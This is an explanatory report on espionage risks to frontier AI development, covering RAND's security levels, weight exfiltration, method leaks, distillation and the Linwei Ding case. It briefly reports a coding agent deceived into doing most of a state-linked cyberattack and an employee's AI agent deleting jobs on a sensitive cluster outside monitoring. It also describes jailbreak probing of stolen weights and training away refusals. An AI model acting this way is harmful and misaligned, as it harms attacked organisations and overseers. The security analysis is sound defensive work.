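# How exposed AI development is to espionage and surveillance, compared with earlier military technologies

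## What there is to steal and to watch in AI development

Espionage against AI development means covertly taking or watching what goes into advanced AI: trained models, research methods, data, chips, buildings and the people who work with them. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, but private companies build most of it. Foreign states and rival firms have reason to want what those companies hold. An American national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting the country's AI from foreign intelligence services a "top-tier intelligence priority", as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues report in *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

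People in the field call the most capable models of their time frontier models, and the companies and institutes that build them frontier developers.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a large network of simple processing units. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce them. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Training requires data, algorithms (the techniques for building and training the network) and compute (processing capacity, which in practice means specialised chips and the power to run them).

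The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect, clean and filter text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which some developers own and others rent, and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

Post-training then prepares the base model for use. It takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge the model's answers and the training program rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, a computer can check the answers instead. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from letting models use more compute when they answer.

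Last, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, then sells access to it. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it questions. The weights normally stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, but some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After release, developers keep gathering feedback and usage data to improve the system.

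According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of February 2026. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

### What each stage leaves exposed

| Asset | Where it sits | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A set of files, with copies wherever the model runs | A working model, given enough chips to run it |
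| Methods | Code, documents, messages and people's memories | The ability to build better models, given chips, data and engineers |
| Training data | The developer's storage, and the firms that collect and label data | Material for its own training, or a place to plant corrupted examples |
| The model's answers | Open to any paying customer | Examples from which to train an imitation |
| User conversations | The developer's logs, and those of firms that resell access | Users' code, plans and questions |
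| Chips | Factories, shipping routes and rented data centres | Knowledge of a developer's capacity, or a hidden way in |
| Buildings and power supply | Large sites, many of them in plain view | Estimates of how much a developer can train, and when |
| Staff | Offices, conferences, social life, the next employer | Explanations, passwords and practical skill |

The weights are the most compact of these assets. RAND, an American policy research organisation, likened them to a developer's "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

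Methods have no such single location. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief can go after whichever copy is least protected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Some methods need tens of thousands of lines of code, but others, including some of the most important, can be explained in a few sentences of conversation.

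The two kinds of theft also bring different benefits. A thief who takes a model's weights and has enough chips can use the model at once, without doing its own research. Stealing a method provides no model to run, but it may help the thief improve every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have made each of its later models more useful. Without chips, data and good engineers, the rival could have done little except sell the technique to someone better equipped.

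User conversations differ from other targets because most of the secrets in them belong to the AI developer's customers. Companies and government offices put source code, drafts and plans into AI systems. A rival that read the logs would learn about these customers as well as the model.

### Taking, observing and gaining access

A rival may steal from an AI company, observe it, or gain access that could later be used for sabotage. Any of these can cost the company money. They also affect the security of the state where it works, for different reasons in each case.

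Stealing from an AI developer means copying its weights, methods or data. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. One consequence for the owner's state is a shorter lead, the time or margin by which its developers are ahead of the nearest rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two trends that help show how much a lead is worth. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain a year. The compute that frontier developers use for training has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends raise effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use them) roughly fifteenfold a year, so a four-month lead is worth about two and a half times the effective compute. A state that is short of chips has particular reason to steal methods,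 since a technique that halves the compute needed for a training run has the same effect as doubling its chips.

It is much less certain how much military advantage a few months would give. Gekker and colleagues write only that "many expect" weights to become a source of geopolitical advantage.

Theft can also put a dangerous model into circulation without its safeguards. Some of those safeguards are filters on the developer's servers, and a thief who runs the weights elsewhere leaves them out. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 comparison that gives some idea of the danger, published by the British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, and asked for working attacks. The most capable closed models (those whose weights the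 developer keeps private) achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, which anyone could soon download, did so on none. On a simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the whole intrusion six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3 did so once in ten.

The testers had switched off the filters around the closed models, so the models ran roughly as they would for a thief. The difference between the two sets of results is therefore a fair first estimate of what theft would have added, in July 2026, to the abilities that were about to become free to everyone. The estimate is rough because Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark, and developers on both sides have since released newer models.

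A developer that runs its own model can also watch for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic, an American frontier developer, detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, a small number of which the group broke into. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect and disrupt them because they were using its commercial service. If they had instead stolen the weights and run the model on their own machines, no provider would have been able to do this.

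Observing means learning about a programme without necessarily taking anything from it. A state can photograph a data centre from orbit, read research papers and job advertisements, test a rival's products or listen to its engineers talk, and much of this is legal. A competing company might use the results to set its prices. A government can use them to work out when a rival will have its next model, how much capacity it holds in reserve and how it plans to use AI in a war. It can then time its own programme, prepare countermeasures or judge whether a threat is a bluff.

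Access for sabotage means a foothold that an intruder keeps for later use, whether in a developer's network, at a chip supplier or in a company that provides power or cloud services. The intruder could corrupt a training run that has occupied tens of thousands of chips for weeks, alter a model's behaviour without its owner noticing, or shut down a data centre during a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers planting harmful code in public software repositories, where it may be picked up in the training data of new models, with effects that take weeks or months to appear.

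Sabotage matters more to a state as more of its institutions rely on the same few models. Gekker and colleagues point out that when one model underlies customer service, software development and decision support, a single failure can spread through all of them. Governments now use such models in national security work too. An intruder who can read files can often change them as well, so a developer that discovers a break-in may not be able to tell whether the intruder intended espionage or sabotage.

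### Who is exposed to whom

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, in data running to at least December 2025.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and most estimates from 2026 place them several months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months for January to late May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. By that measure, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind as of 3 December 2026, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

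However, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent on 9 October, the lowest on record. This does not necessarily conflict with the American counts, because two models can differ slightly in score and still be three months apart. The gap looks wider in cyber skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an undated Epoch AI analysis, placed the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. It is also unclear whether the gap will keep shrinking. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders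 can test, so they would miss a stronger model that a company keeps to itself.

The main American complaint against China concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, had drawn billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Both documents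 come from one side of the rivalry and argue for countermeasures.

The United States spies on China too, although there is little public evidence about AI in particular. In 2014, documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, which now supplies AI chips to Chinese developers. American agencies do not need to steal model weights that Chinese companies have already published, but training data, unpublished methods, chip supplies, unreleased models and military plans would still be worth spying on.

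The success of open-weight models has created another kind of exposure inside the United States. The House committee found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and warned that their behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Their low price is a large part of their appeal. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argued in September that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

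Some allies of the United States are exposed because they are home to suppliers that American developers depend on, and those suppliers are also espionage targets. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan, a close American partner, manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. Secrets about American AI therefore pass through companies that Washington does not govern.

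Most allies also depend on models that they neither own nor control. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the compute for developing and running frontier systems, according to an April 2026 index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. These allies' conversations with the models are also held on a foreign company's servers.

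### The comparison with state arsenals

Governments have long experience of guarding military technology. They built nuclear weapons at fenced sites, with staff vetted by security services. Private firms that built warships or aircraft worked under government secrecy rules and sold to state-approved buyers. Secrets still leaked, most famously to Soviet spies in the wartime atomic bomb project.

AI companies work under very different conditions from earlier military programmes. They hire researchers from many countries, rent other firms' data centres and make money by letting the public use their products. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems. Gekker and colleagues observe that, "unlike traditional defense assets", frontier systems are mainly held by private companies, and that the United States has made no clear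 commitment to protect them or respond to attacks on them. They think adversaries may reasonably consider the risks of attempting theft or sabotage acceptable.

Whether AI is more exposed than any earlier military technology depends on how much of the capability a thief can carry away in a file or a conversation, how many chips and how much practical skill it takes to use what was stolen, and how soon the owner's next model makes it obsolete.

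## Stealing a trained model

A frontier model's weights hold the result of the developer's whole investment in one set of files, so a thief who copies them can skip most of the work of building a model. According to a 2024 RAND study, the thief would still need only the compute to run the model, which the study priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers of units fit together. Many engineers at a developer know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

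Someone who steals the drawings of an engine still has to build it, but copied model weights give the same answers as the original from the first day. Copying does not interrupt the owner's service, so traces of the transfer in the logs may be the only sign of the theft. The loss is also permanent. Anthropic could switch off its own two models when the American licensing order came in June 2026, but this would not have disabled a copy in another country's data centre.

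A developer can't keep a model's weights in just one place if it offers the model to customers. Every group of chips that answers customers' questions needs the weights in its memory, so every data centre that serves the model holds copies. RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on finished models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and the machines of any outside organisation that runs the model. A thief can target whichever of these is least protected.

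### How long the copying takes

The size of the file gives the owner some protection because it slows the transfer. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish it overnight. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about 18.5 days.

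Compression shortens these times. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, would need a little over nine days on the slower connection, which is still a long time to send a steady flow of data out of a building without anyone questioning it.

This is why developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic does so, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report of that month. The company also monitors for unusual activity and requires the most privileged cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour. A thief who depended on one such account would have to re-authenticate four times during the fast transfer and more than 440 times during the slow one. The limit therefore gives the other defences more chances to catch the theft, though it does not stop it by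 itself.

A low enough limit on outbound data might make the theft hardly worth the trouble. At about 1.5 megabits a second, transferring the 2-terabyte file would take four months, which is roughly how far the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in early 2026.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would barely notice, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to normal work. Both sides could be right, because clusters differ in how much data they need to send out. Text is compact, so a research cluster that sends out only a few results can work under a tight limit, but a busy public service needs a much looser one. If the service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, it sends out 32 megabits a second, and in under six days it sends out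 as much data as the weights contain. A thief who could disguise pieces of the weights as answers could stay within any limit that let the service work.

According to its public roadmap, Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service by October 2026 that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If the check proved reliable at full scale, it would detect smuggled data. Neither this check nor a network limit would stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

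### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence. They listed 38 methods an attacker could use to access a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

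| Route to the weights | Number of methods | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software, including flaws its maker does not know about |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Obtaining staff logins, or widening the access they give |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using accidental or deliberate weaknesses in the system that checks identity |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding badly configured systems or less protected copies |
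| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping, or reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering buildings, with armed break-in and military takeover at the extreme |
| Suppliers | 3 | Reaching the developer through its vendors, equipment or borrowed code |
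| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or placing a candidate in a job |

Past break-ins show that being strong in only one of these areas helps little. Attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on one employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

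The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. The researchers used these scores to assign each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against.

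| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Who they might be | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups with other priorities | Not specified |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
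| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations a year that such a state cares about most | 8 |

A developer begins to defend itself against states when it moves from SL3 to SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of OC4 or OC5 attackers. States can also stockpile zero-days, software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered. For SL4, RAND's team therefore recommended protections built into hardware rather than software at the most important points, including for the limits on outgoing data. It also recommended confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them. In 2024 the team judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

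By RAND's definition, the leading countries can each mount more than a hundred OC4 attacks a year. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. A state that already has the tools and staff spends little extra to attack one more company, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to how safe that company is.

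The levels are based on expert judgement about what a set of measures should achieve, rather than on tests against real intelligence agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed over whether a developer had to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered essential and others unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presented the levels as a guide for security teams and warned against treating them as a complete standard.

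Most of the analysis also assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. RAND's researchers noted that a developer will find it much harder to protect a model if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use their powers against domestic companies.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, saw a mismatch between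 what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. Reuters, which carried the story, could not verify it independently.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can't see how well a company has set up its defences, and RAND's researchers had described rating real systems as "a challenging and even controversial task". But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, and Anthropic's own statements suggest much the same rating.

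In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections for model weights are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-day flaws. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against these attackers. Anthropic is in a better position to judge its own defences than those of its competitors.

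Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3) is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders whom ASL-3 does not, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic (2023) amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, to exclude all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

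Even so, when Anthropic brought ASL-3 into force, it described more than a hundred security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only software that the company has approved. Its earlier plans for the standard included planting fake weights as bait to expose anyone who touched them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well all this works. The August report lists ten controls, but the public version omits the caveats on six and does not identify which six.

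Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for reasons that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets out:

- As the company adds computing capacity, it spreads its models over more providers, and some of them have weaker security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than defences are, which helps attackers.
- Developers are making it harder to extract a model's abilities through its public service, by checking customers' identities and by making the answers less useful for training imitations. Stealing the weights then becomes more attractive by comparison.

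If developers succeed in blocking distillation, rivals may shift some of the effort they now spend querying models to breaking in and stealing them. A successful break-in would give a rival much more than distillation does.

In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aimed to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building more of its own. Its stated goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hoped and expected its existing measures to remain sufficient for that, but wrote that it could not promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

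### What the record of thefts can show

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The December 2026 reports about OpenAI and Anthropic describe weak defences but do not mention a theft.

RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers, appeared online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4, then the leading system. Both cases became known because somebody posted the files publicly. An intelligence service would have strong reason to keep a theft secret, so the public record probably includes careless or attention-seeking leakers but omits professional spies.

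The less often thefts become public, the weaker the evidence that a lack of confirmed cases provides against a theft having happened. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that some state has stolen a frontier model at 30 per cent. If eight in ten thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 8 per cent. If only one in ten did, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but RAND's interviews suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Many of the national security experts interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noted that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years.

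Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how a developer learns that something has gone wrong. In one, contractors at firms that label data for the company used a flaw to obtain an access key that let them reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, though nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this through an outside tip. It shut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, but by then the model had been within reach for roughly two weeks.

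In the other incident, an AI agent working for an employee deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's monitoring did not cover that agent, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. That monitoring exists to catch misbehaving AI systems, so its gaps don't prove that protection of the weights has similar gaps. But a tip and visible damage revealed these two incidents, and a careful theft of weights might produce neither.

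Some indirect evidence also suggests that Chinese AI companies have not been working from stolen American weights. In September 2026, American agencies reported that six Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens from the best American models through their public services, which the companies would have had less reason to do if they already had the weights. This evidence is fairly weak, because a government might steal a model and not share it with commercial companies, or a company might have the weights of one model and want answers from a newer one. It also doesn't show whether other states have stolen any models.

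### What a thief could do with the file

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it. Ten data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold a 2-terabyte model, and a few more would provide working space. Many companies and universities could afford that. It would be enough for a team of hackers or weapons engineers to use the model every day without its developer seeing what they did.

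A state that wanted thousands of AI agents working on research, or wanted to offer the model to its whole economy, would need data centres full of chips. The value of a stolen model therefore depends on what the thief wants it for. A spy agency could get much of the benefit with very little hardware, but a country short of chips would have to take capacity away from its own models to run the stolen one widely.

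Criminals who stole a model would also risk having it shut down. NTIA, the US government agency that studied models with openly available weights, observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The authorities can order the company running the data centre to take a model down. A state with its own data centres doesn't face this risk.

The thief would also get a less restricted model than most paying customers do. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering the same weights as two products. It sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, and kept Mythos 5, which had fewer of those filters, for invited organisations. Anyone who stole the weights of one would have had both. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and these safeguards are part of the weights. A thief can weaken them with a little more training,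 which takes far less compute than building the model did.

A state might want to study the model as well as use it. With the weights on its own machines, it could make millions of attempts to find inputs that cause the model to misbehave, and the developer would see none of them. As long as the developer kept the same weights in service, the state could use these weaknesses against the developer's customers, which might include government offices. This may be the part of the threat that measures of a country's lead miss most, because a state could benefit from it even if its own models were just as good.

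The thief could also use the weights to develop other models. It could adapt the stolen model to its own purposes, for example by training it further on military documents, or have it write as many training examples as it liked. These examples would be better than the ones paying customers can get, because the thief could read all of the model's reasoning. Anthropic, for instance, shows most users only a summary of its models' reasoning, partly so that rivals can't train on the full version.

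However, the file doesn't show how to make the next model. It leaves out the training data, the training code and the record of failed experiments. A thief would need to steal those separately, and RAND's later study of research methods found them harder to protect than weights. Without them, or good researchers of its own, the thief would have a model that stayed the same while the developer released better ones. To keep up by theft alone, it would have to break in again for each new model.

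## Leaks of research methods and results

A research method can leak from a developer without anyone moving a large file, because an engineer who understands it can carry it in memory. RAND's researchers call such methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or more capable. A 300-word description of one takes up about 2 kilobytes, a billionth of the size of a 2-terabyte weights file. A 10-megabit-per-second connection would take 18.5 days to transfer the weights, but less than two thousandths of a second to transfer the description.

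Methods are harder to isolate than model weights. From its second level up, RAND's security scale for weights requires them to stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate methods in this way, because people have to use them. Every engineer who applies a technique has to know it, so a spy could bribe or overhear any of these engineers, or a rival could hire them.

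Some methods are much harder to hide than others. Participants in the RAND study said the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Rivals can also work out some methods from the finished product, as they did with models that reason at length before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the product.

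Some leaks would help even a thief with few chips. Techniques for post-training, or for getting better answers from a finished model, take little compute to apply, so a small group could use stolen ones to improve an open-weight model.

### RAND's study of how methods leak

RAND consulted twenty specialists in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Before the workshop, the specialists assessed what each of RAND's five classes of attacker could do and how well five draft levels of security would hold up, answering yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether a developer could counter it. RAND converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5 and adjusted the draft levels where attackers scored much higher or lower than defences. It also reviewed published cases and held follow-up interviews.

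RAND listed 44 attack methods, which it calls attack vectors, in the same nine categories as its earlier list of 38 for weights. Most apply to both kinds of asset, but the balance differs. The table combines the four categories that deal with software, passwords and access control.

| Category | Methods for stealing weights | Methods for stealing insights |
|---|---|---|
| Software, passwords and access control | 15 | 10 |
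| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| People | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

The counts depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each category, but the six methods they added specifically for insights support the same conclusion. Three involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Two involve people: former employees, and conversations in which a spy draws out information. The last is corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

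The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000. They gave similar ratings to attacks through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. All of these attacks exploit mistakes by the defender, so the attacker needs little skill. The experts worried most about employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events.

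These ratings are the judgements of twenty people, and a yes-or-no question can't measure how often an attack works or how much it reveals. An amateur who gets a departing engineer talking may learn nothing of value. The finding is evidence that a developer can't screen out this threat by looking only for well-funded opponents, but it is weaker evidence of how many secrets have leaked.

An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also show one team's restricted technique to an engineer on another team, even if no one intends it.

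RAND then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as its scale for securing model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and a developer also needs suitable protection for its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | How the developer divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test copies of models | No specific rule |
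| ISL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, staff training | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Monitoring of staff behaviour, document labels, a ban on personal devices for research | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies | Shielded rooms, rules on travel and publication | Encryption separates compartments, so no single insider can reach everything |
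| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, government-style vetting, living quarters on site | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments |

The researchers thought most frontier developers might already have many of the measures at the first two levels. The top two levels would change how a company works and might require government help. Specialists disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

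### What stolen methods are worth in compute

From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every eight months. At that rate, stealing methods *t* months ahead of its own multiplies a state's effective compute by 2^(*t*/8), or about 4.8 for an 18-month lead. A state with 100,000 chips that stole such a lead could, in principle, train models as if it had about 480,000.

Ho and colleagues, who estimated the eight-month halving time in 2024, gave a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Eighteen months of insights would be worth about a 12-fold increase in compute if the halving time is five months, and about a 2.4-fold increase if it is 14 months.

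*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which RAND also cites, gives a newer estimate. It measures how quickly the price of running models of a given ability had fallen, removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, and attributes roughly a threefold gain a year to better algorithms, or about 5.2-fold over 18 months. The two estimates agree closely, although the older one is for training models and the newer one is for running them.

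A real thief would probably gain less than either figure, because researchers publish some of what they learn and rivals discover some of it independently. If half of the halvings over those 18 months came from methods the thief already had, the other half would be equivalent to only about 2.2 times the compute. Eighteen months is also longer than the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models. By the same formula, seven months is equivalent to 1.8 times the compute, and some of that gap is due to chips rather than methods.

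The figure could be too low. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out most of the gains from post-training.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. Starting in spring 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by spring 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets. This figure is probably lower because much of what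 he copied was less sensitive.

The secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a network card that carries data between them. With enough money and engineers, a rival could have used these secrets to build better machines for training its own models.

In June 2022 Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme that encourages people to bring their skills to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". That December, less than two weeks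 before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The defence had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

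It did not last. Under American law, economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had already ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors therefore did not need to find a Chinese handler, but they had to show what Ding intended or knew when he took the files.

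The espionage counts against Ding failed because of the dates. He finished uploading the documents in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September onwards. Prosecutors argued that he had planned this since 2022. On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give officials the secrets. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

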